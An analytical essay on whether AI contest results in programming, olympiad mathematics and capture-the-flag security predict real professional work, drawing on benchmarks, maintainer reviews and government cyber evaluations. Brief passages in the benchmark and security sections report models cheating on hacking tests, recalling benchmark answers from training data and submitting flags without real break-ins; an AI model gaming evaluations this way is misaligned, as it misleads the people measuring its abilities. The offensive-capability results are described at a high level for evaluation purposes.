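In programming, researchers can compare a model's contest results with how well its code meets professional standards. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, as many as the best human team. METR has asked the maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes their projects accept, to judge code that GPT-5 wrote for those projects.

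### The contest record

| Contest | AI system | Its result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | OpenAI | Second place | First place |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | Google | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems, 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
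| International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), 2026 | Nvidia | 535 of 600 points | 498 points |

At the ICPC final, OpenAI's system got the same PDF of problems and the same five hours as the students, and sent its programs to an official judge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, the system combined GPT-5 with an experimental model that chose which answers to submit. The experimental model also solved the hardest problem, on the ninth submission. Google's system started ten minutes late but solved eight problems within 45 minutes. Several copies of Google's model proposed solutions, ran them and revised them based on all the attempts. Lin and Cheng note that the organisers confirmed Google's solutions but did not check the system that produced them.

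The 2026 AtCoder final was harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* describes an exhibition match at an event OpenAI sponsored. After two hours, OpenAI's system had solved all but two problems, while no human had solved more than one. It needed about three hours for the fourth problem and longer for the fifth. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released that week. The model had no internet access, but a small program around it let it spend more computing power on each problem. Minaiev said OpenAI couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

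People and AI systems had the same time limits in these contests, but the systems could do far more within them, including writing more programs for each problem than any person could. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report that their model Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC scored 304 out of 600 on the 2025 IOI when it wrote one program per problem, well short of the 438 needed for gold. They then had it write up to 200 programs for each problem, submit ten that differed from one another and use the marks to guide the next round. After five rounds, and up to 1,000 programs per problem, it had 502 points and had used all 50 submissions allowed per problem, the same limit that human contestants have.

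A version built for the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) beat the best human by 37 points. Ficek and colleagues ran it live, before the problems were public, but the run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it. The method needs official scores for each batch of submissions, and few customers would provide them.

AtCoder's algorithm problems also need unusually little programming, and the competitor known as Psyho described them as very heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement. AtCoder's heuristic contests are closer to engineering because they reward gradual improvement. In the 2025 heuristic final, OpenAI's model ran for ten hours without human help, lost its early lead about halfway through and finished second to Psyho. One contest is weak evidence that models were worse at long work, but a person still won it in the same year that OpenAI's system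 got a perfect score at the ICPC.

### Fixing bugs in existing software

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of models on real software for about two years. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the fix, then changes the code. Hidden tests check that the change works and hasn't broken anything else. As in a contest, software grades the work, but the model has to work inside a large program that other people wrote.

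OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026, after the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the request, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check for three bugs, only one of which is described in the request. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the leading models had little room left to improve.

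Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting name that the request did not state, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes. OpenAI then tested models from three companies, including its own, and found that models from each could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed".

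OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The top score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably came from lax tests that accept incomplete fixes. But the broken tasks can account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, so at least 27 points came from tasks that worked. Models did get much better at this kind of task, but it is unclear how much better.

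### Passing the tests and getting merged

When someone proposes a change to a software project as a *pull request*, a maintainer reads it and decides whether to merge it into the project. The maintainer can reject a change even if it passes the tests. METR first compared test results with reviewers' judgments in 2025, when its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

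The models passed the hidden tests on about 56% of the 95 tasks on average, but the maintainers would have merged their changes on only about 21%. Maintainers are also inconsistent. METR showed them 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. After adjusting for this, METR puts the gap between passing the tests and getting merged at 24 percentage points. The 68% is uncertain by about 13 points either way, which METR's error margins leave out. If the true rate were about 55%, the low end of that range, the gap would still be about 18 points.

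METR got similar results when it also counted changes that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that the maintainers weren't just rejecting good work over trivial matters of style. Some of the rejected changes passed the tests but didn't fix the original bug, and some broke other parts of the program. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

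GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. GPT-5's strong ICPC result was therefore a poor guide to whether a maintainer would like its code. The contest system had advantages that GPT-5 lacked in METR's study, including a second model to choose among its answers, but such a model would have helped only if it could recognise code that maintainers want.

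METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model got one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, even though a real project would often require them. The gap seemed to grow by about 10 points a year, but that trend largely disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available when they were released.

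### One change from start to finish

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge a model's work. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning their own standards into checks. Some checks are "blockers", whose failure would stop the merge. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the checks it passes.

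One task comes from a C++ project called jsonschema, whose code prints warnings in many places. The model has to write a single function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and always sends the message to the error output, then use it throughout the project. FrontierCode has several kinds of check for a change like this:

- Hidden tests check that the program behaves correctly.
- The project's own build process checks the formatting and looks for common mistakes.
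- The model's own tests run on the old code, where they must fail. A test that passes there can't be detecting the change.
- Limits on files and changed lines catch unnecessary edits.
- A language model reads the code and compares it with the maintainer's written criteria for quality.

Documentation has no category of its own, though a maintainer could include it in the written criteria.

Claude Opus 4.8's version prints exactly the right warnings but scores zero. When a warning is several lines long, it calls `LOG_WARNING()` for the first line and writes the rest directly to the error output. `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes there too, but if somebody later changed it to write to a file, only the first line would go to the file. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the change loses all its points at the quality stage, despite doing what the user asked. In a real project, the maintainer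 would probably leave a short comment, and the contributor would fix the problem in a minute or two. The zero is fair as a judgment of whether the change is ready to merge, but it greatly exaggerates how much work remains.

The overall score also depends heavily on which tasks Cognition includes. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later revision gives a score of zero to runs that make unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution.

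Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), launched in October, has 43% more blockers than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the model should fix both.

Cognition reports scores on both versions for eight models, which scored between 44% and 55% on version 1.1 but between 18% and 46% on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 9 points, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 lost more than 26. An employer who saw only the older scores might have thought the models were nearly interchangeable.

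Fable 5.2 has the best result in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), at 49.1%. A change scores zero if it fails a blocker and can't score more than 100%, so at least 49% of Fable 5.2's attempts must have cleared every blocker. That suggests a large improvement on the models METR studied, especially since the human fixes in METR's sample averaged only about 17 lines.

A human contributor probably wouldn't score 100% either. METR's maintainers turned down nearly a third of the changes their own projects had accepted. FrontierCode may also be stricter than the projects it draws on. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found rare cases that the original code had missed. Some changes that fail the benchmark might therefore be good enough for the project.

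### Did the contests predict the engineering gains?

Models reached the top of programming contests in 2025. A little over a year later, the best model could clear maintainers' blockers on about half of a set of difficult tasks. One explanation is that models won contests through a general ability to reason about programs, which also helped them with engineering. Another is that companies trained models on engineering tasks, and the models would have improved at them even without the contest wins.

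The timing alone can't show whether both skills come from a general ability, since two unrelated skills will rise together if companies keep improving both. There is some evidence that they do. OpenAI said that it had not trained any of its 2025 ICPC models specifically for the contest, and its 2026 AtCoder system used a model much like one it was about to sell. Those results gave the public an early look at a strong general-purpose model. Still, a developer that didn't train a model for a particular contest may have trained it on many similar problems. Lin and Cheng say that Google trained Gemini on some of the hardest problems programmers have faced.

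Lin and Cheng also argue that contests and engineering both require understanding a complex problem, planning a solution in several steps and carrying it out flawlessly. Engineers do need those skills, but the jsonschema change failed because of an unstated requirement, and contest organisers try to state every requirement.

The best evidence that engineering training matters comes from models that are good at either contest problems or software engineering but weaker at the other. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that solved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 ICPC final, as many as Google's system had. They compared it with three other models on many benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest problems.

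| Model | LiveCodeBench Pro, medium difficulty | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 3.5% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 17.8% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 23.2% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 27.6% | 50.2% |

Nemotron-3-Nano came last on both contest problems and real software. The other three models ranked in the opposite order on real software from their order on contest problems. Contamination might have raised Qwen's SWE-bench score, but Qwen also did nearly twice as well as Cascade 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate test of command-line tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that future models need a broader base of knowledge and more training on tasks that use tools over many steps.

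Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Nemotron-3-Nano share a base model, and Cascade 2 is better at both programming contests and software engineering. Yang and colleagues trained Cascade 2 on both contest problems and software engineering tasks, so there is no way to tell how much of the 11-point gain on SWE-bench came from the contest problems.

Specialised training can also raise contest scores a lot. Ficek and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 22,000 contest problems. Its score on LiveCodeBench Pro rose from 17.6% to 71.6%, a point below an untuned Nemotron model about 18 times its size. (These scores cover more than the medium problems in the table.) Someone who looked only at contest problems could easily conclude that the two models were equally capable.

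Engineering training therefore probably explains more of the recent gains than contest skill does. A contest win by a general-purpose model is still a good reason to try that model on real software, but a win by a system built for the contest is much weaker evidence. Ficek and colleagues' small model gained 54 points in contests after extra training that consisted of contest problems. Testing it on FrontierCode before and after that training would be a fairly direct way to measure how much the training also helped it write code that a maintainer would merge.

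## Olympiad mathematics and research mathematics

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. An OpenAI researcher called the result a "moon landing moment". Many mathematicians replied that olympiad results are weak evidence of research ability. By December 2026, models had helped settle some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, so we can now test that claim.

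### The objection

In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl argued that olympiad problems hardly compare with research problems. Olympiad contestants get nine hours, while a problem at the frontier of research can take nine years. Riehl quoted Kevin Buzzard, now a professor at Imperial College London, who arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an olympiad gold medal and was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

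Research takes longer largely because mathematicians don't know at the start whether they can solve an open question or what mathematics it will require. Olympiad problems, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes as puzzles with known answers, need only school mathematics. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s relied on theories of elliptic curves and modular forms that other mathematicians had built over decades, mostly for other purposes. Skill with school techniques would not have been enough. Wiles also had to decide that the problem was worth years of work. Medallists become research mathematicians unusually often, but they spend years learning such theories first.

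There were also doubts about the medals. Riehl pointed out that models often write many solutions and submit the best, which is like letting several students compare answers before handing one in. The olympiad's president said the organisers could not check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. Five models then available to the public had failed to produce any complete solutions. In Riehl's field, every model Riehl asked made the same subtle mistake.

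The objection looked sound for most of the following year. In early 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that olympiad gold was still "a pretty good baseline" for the hardest problems models could solve. Models had also solved a few open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* notes that it was hard to tell whether those questions mattered or whether anyone had seriously tried to answer them.

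### What models solved in 2026

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from OpenAI, reports that the company found the disproof while evaluating the model. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems for a project called First Proof. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten problems got a passing answer from at least one of four AI systems.

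The Standard reports that models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned full marks at the olympiad in July, which only seven of the 666 human contestants managed. Xiaohongshu said the organisers had graded its solutions and that the rules prohibited human help. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the same problems to four other models and said they all scored 42 out of 42.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult problems with known answers, remained hard for AI models only a little longer. Its top level, Tier 4, is meant for leading experts. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The percentages roughly fit a set of 41 problems, so Astra probably missed one.

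AI models then began to solve famous problems. In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on a single line. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had shown that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November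 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

Two weeks later, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any four-dimensional space that matches a sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, with no creases. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that at least one counterexample, called an "exotic" sphere, exists, and the accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many.

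A list of successes can mislead if someone picks the problems afterwards. To avoid this, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. A frequently mentioned problem isn't necessarily deep, and the count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI. But the increase is so large that a different ranking probably wouldn't remove it.

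djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single example can refute a statement about every object of some kind, and a computer can search through a great many examples, whereas a proof has to cover every case. If models were winning mostly by search, their results would say less about the theory-building that Wiles's proof needed. Among the top 300 problems, however, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found nearly the same share, 78 of 372, in OpenAI's October release.

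### Stronger models, and how much help they had

These results all came from later models, several of them still unreleased, rather than from the models that won gold in 2025. GPT-5, released a month after the 2025 olympiad, is more than a year's progress behind Astra on Epoch's capability index. Buzzard's comparison was therefore a fair description of the gold-winning models but a poor guide to what models could do 16 months later.

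A teenage gold medallist learns the rest of mathematics over the next decade, while an AI model's successor can arrive within months. Google's system had needed two to three days to reach silver standard in 2024, so the 2025 gold was most informative as evidence of how quickly models were improving. Extrapolating from that improvement would have produced a better forecast than asking what a human medallist can do. Olympiad skill didn't necessarily cause the later results, since developers were improving many skills at once.

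By July 2026 the olympiad had also become little use for ranking models. At least six models had full marks, according to their makers or Das, but the proofs of the most famous problems came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

For most of the October results, little of the improvement came from spending more on each problem. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI used an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which they estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI said almost all of the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). There were exceptions, including a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis that came from outside the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more computing.

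The number of failures matters as much as the cost of a success. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, Willison (2026) noticed that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried. A writer at Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1% to 5%. The writer added that AI had solved only three of the 50 problems in Epoch's separate collection of open questions, and that those three were mostly among the less interesting ones.

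The October release included the previously missing number of problems OpenAI had given the model, about 4,000. OpenAI counted about 234 of the 372 results (63%) as full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. If failures cost as much as successes, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000.

A model's 6% score on research problems is far below its score of nearly 100% on contests, but it is also well above human performance. Specialists had failed to solve these problems, and a human expert given three hours on each would probably have solved almost none. The gap between the model's scores therefore doesn't necessarily confirm the original objection.

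People gave much more help with some of the most famous results. Alpöge had been interested in the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. We can't tell from this whether Claude would have found the proof with a less expert partner.

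Models also drew on methods that people had invented. The OpenAI papers on four-dimensional spheres contain two proofs, one of which uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison was delighted that the proof followed their programme. Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two very different problems and called the solutions "deeply creative". Human mathematicians build on each other's work too, so this is no reason to discount the results. The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to assess. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours among mathematicians about where the proof came from, and OpenAI denied all the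 allegations.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Contest success should carry over to professional work better in mathematics than in almost any other field. Olympiad markers and journal referees both start by checking whether a proof is complete and correct, which they can determine from the proof itself. A correct proof of an open problem is also a large part of what a research mathematician hopes to produce. In software, by contrast, METR's maintainers rejected many changes that had passed every test. In medicine, a doctor may have to wait weeks to learn whether a treatment worked.

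Lean makes the checking mechanical. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked. A confident tone, which can sway a human reader, has no effect on the result. The mathematician Yang Hui He raised this worry in 2025, when he told Scientific American that OpenAI's o4-mini had mastered "proof by intimidation".

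A reliable check also makes a model useful even if it often fails, because Lean can reject the failed attempts automatically. Developers can use the same check in training, on research theorems as well as contest problems.

People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking, which is usually far easier than checking the proof. One October result proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they had not been ruled out. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the Lean library's own definition of the function. The length of the proof hardly matters for this check, because a specialist only has to read the statement.

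Only 42% of the results OpenAI released in October came with complete Lean proofs, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Some subjects are hard to formalise because nobody has entered their basic definitions into Lean. Lean accepted one of the two proofs about four-dimensional spheres, but Morrison found that the other, which used lasagna modules, had no Lean version, and the community had barely begun to formalise the theory behind it.

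In a 2025 article, Riehl wrote that she would trust a model's proof only if she or a proof assistant could verify it, and that models "aren't quite there, yet". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets her condition for trust.

### Explaining, judging and asking

A proof can pass Lean's checks and still be hard for people to understand. The October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for years, calls the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the mathematician Melissa Lee on a senior colleague who said that, as a journal editor, he would have put another of the papers straight in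 the bin. The Riemann proof came with a four-page note and no full paper. OpenAI promised better exposition and citations in future releases in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

These are reactions from a few specialists, and nobody seems to have measured models' mathematical writing systematically. Some mathematicians think the writing matters more than the theorems. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", and that theorems alone are not enough. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines but does not predict a future in which progress stalls even though AI is far better than people at mathematics. Better models may fix part of the problem. When Moshkovitz asked Astra for a clear statement of one part of the Unique Games argument, it assembled one from claims scattered through the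 paper.

There is even less evidence on whether models can judge importance. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October proofs covered 90 of the "top 500" open problems, but language models produced that ranking by comparing problems in pairs. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) says the ranking is not an expert consensus. By contrast, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that mathematicians, chiefly an editorial board, sorted its collection of open problems by significance. Comparing a model's ranking with the board's would be a simple first test of the model's judgement. Counting papers does not show how important the work is. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that preprint submissions have doubled in some areas in under a year, but says the value of the extra work is difficult to determine.

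The olympiad, FrontierMath and First Proof all supply the question, so none of them tests the ability to pose one. People also posed the open problems that models solved, and this took work. Erdős often stated his problems ambiguously, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the main list of them, had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The nearest thing to a measurement of this skill is METR's finding, from outside mathematics, that models were poor at designing useful tests of AI.

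One writer's experience gives a rough idea of how much these other activities matter. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) reports being about 50% more productive with AI, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. Most of dynomight's time still goes on other work, such as thinking of theorems to prove, understanding the arguments and reorganising them until they are clear.

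## Capture-the-flag results and real security work

Software can check a flag as easily as Lean can check a proof, but a security tester's client wants to know whether somebody could break in and what to do about it.

### From no flags to full marks

Anthropic entered Claude in seven security contests in 2025. Two were purely defensive, and the other five set puzzles.

| Contest in 2025 | Challenges solved | Place |
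|---|---|---|
| picoCTF (March) | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 teams |
| Hack The Box AI vs Human (March) | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF (April) | None | – |
| DEF CON qualifier (April) | None | – |
| Airbnb (June) | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

How good Claude looked depended mostly on the contest. picoCTF is meant for secondary-school pupils, though anyone can enter, and more than a third of the teams solved nothing. The DEF CON qualifier attracts the best players in the world. At the Airbnb event, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days.

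A year later, there were few puzzles left that models couldn't solve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its own CTF tasks by the experience they require, up to an expert level of ten years or more. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in April 2026. By May, Mythos Preview had solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI estimates that those tasks would take an expert 8 to 12 hours, though it has timed few people on them.

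In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, calls the public benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells AI-run attack tests, so Slater has a reason to dismiss the free alternatives, but independent evidence also points to saturation. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at turning flaws into working attacks. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models hardly showed this difference, because both models scored close to the maximum.

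### Human contests after AI

Human players now have access to the same models. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared six years of records from picoCTF, a contest run by Carnegie Mellon University. The top team finished 5,150 points ahead of the fiftieth in 2021, but by 2026 the top fifty teams all got full marks and only speed separated them. The median time before somebody solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026, and the share of the field that solved a typical hard challenge roughly tripled, to over 18%.

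The records don't show who used AI, so Kearns and colleagues infer it by ruling out other explanations. They report that the challenges were as difficult as before. Leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solutions among weaker teams, whereas in 2026 the fast solutions began as soon as the contest opened. Some players also revealed their AI use when they wrote to the organisers to contest their disqualification or to ask for the removal of websites with made-up flags. Their AI agents had found the flags on those websites and submitted them unchecked.

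Before AI tools were common, 84% of returning players ranked higher, relative to the field, in their second contest than in their first. After 2023, only 41% did. Kearns and colleagues suggest that players who rely on AI may be learning less, but a player can improve and still fall in the rankings if everyone else improves faster.

The loss of information is clearer for employers, because a place in the top fifty used to be a sign of unusual skill but may now show only that a team had a good model and started promptly. Kearns and colleagues expect meaningful comparison to move to classrooms and local events, where people can see how others work.

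### What a flag proves

A model can sometimes get a flag without breaking into anything. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to review the records of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges. The models recovered 1,056 flags, but the records showed a real break-in before the flag appeared for only 62% to 87% of them, depending on the benchmark. Counting only those flags cut every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the models' ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, though six models are too few to measure it precisely.

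Around half of the cases that the stricter count removes appear to be legitimate solves, in which the model worked out the flag in its reasoning. The flag first appeared there in 127 of the removed cases. Human reviewers decided that the model had worked out 115 of these flags and remembered nine from training.

Old puzzles may inflate scores by more than this. Milner and colleagues cite another study, in which AI agents solved 14.4% of a reused set of challenges but 6.3% of those in live contests, though the live challenges may have been harder. Web search nearly doubled one agent's score, partly because the agent found published solutions. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

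### What the puzzle leaves out

Even an honestly won flag comes from an unusually convenient target. A typical puzzle differs from a professional test in at least five ways:

- The organisers planted a flaw, so the player knows that there is a way in.
- The player knows exactly what to look for and when to stop.
- Nobody is defending the system.
- Setting off alarms costs nothing.
- A wrong answer costs little, whereas a false report to a client wastes engineers' time.

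Newer tests put some of these difficulties back. The security lab Irregular tested the same two OpenAI models on short, well-defined tasks and on real products with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how much the results depend on the choice of test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
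| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware | 15% (34 of 226) | 38% (86 of 226) |

On real products, both models failed most of the time, but Astra succeeded two and a half times as often as Sol. The short-task scores in the first two rows put the models in the right order, but both models scored so high, with Astra only slightly ahead, that the results exaggerated how much the models could do and hid most of the improvement. Irregular had also sorted the real targets by expected difficulty. Astra did better on the "hard" targets (39%) than on the "medium" ones (30%), so what experts find difficult is only a rough guide to what a model will find difficult. Neither model broke into any of the targets in the top category, "elite".

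Benchmarks built from known flaws in real software fall between capture-the-flag contests and real security work. Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' scripts. The model is told where each flaw is and has to turn it into a working attack. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on these flaws but 39% on a newer set from June to August 2026. The new flaws may be harder, or Astra's training may have included public discussion of the old ones. *ExploitGym* (2026), a similar benchmark, uses a second model to check that the attack used the intended flaw. Astra scored 42% on it.

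Models do even worse at finding some flaws that involve no obvious programming error. In a business-logic flaw, the program works as written, but its rules allow something they shouldn't, such as using one discount voucher twice. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) collected 132 real examples, and the best system in its main comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, found 23% of them. To find such flaws, a tester has to understand what the business meant to allow, which capture-the-flag puzzles seldom require.

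Attack-defence contests add opponents. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found that models got about 70% on questions about security but succeeded in only 20% to 40% of attack-defence scenarios. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) uses a scoring method that penalises false alarms. A model reports every flaw it can find in a system, and the method measures what share of the reports are correct, what share of the known flaws the model found and how often it reported the same one twice.

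### Taking over a simulated company

AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can keep an attack going. The main one, "The Last Ones", simulates a company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. SpecterOps, the security company that built the ranges, explains in *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* that it bases scenarios on attacks its staff have carried out for real clients.

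| Model | Date of result | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 8 of 10 |

The Opus 5 result comes from AISI's findings in the model's system card, as quoted in onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*. The Kimi K3 result comes from a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) adds that the strongest US models now complete 28.5 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards, so these scores don't show what an ordinary customer could make the models do.

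Ten attempts are too few to separate models with similar results. A model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed in three to seven of them about 89% of the time. The human baseline is also rough. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours, but the estimate doesn't cover how often experts would finish, so we can't tell whether six takeovers in ten attempts is better or worse than a professional would manage.

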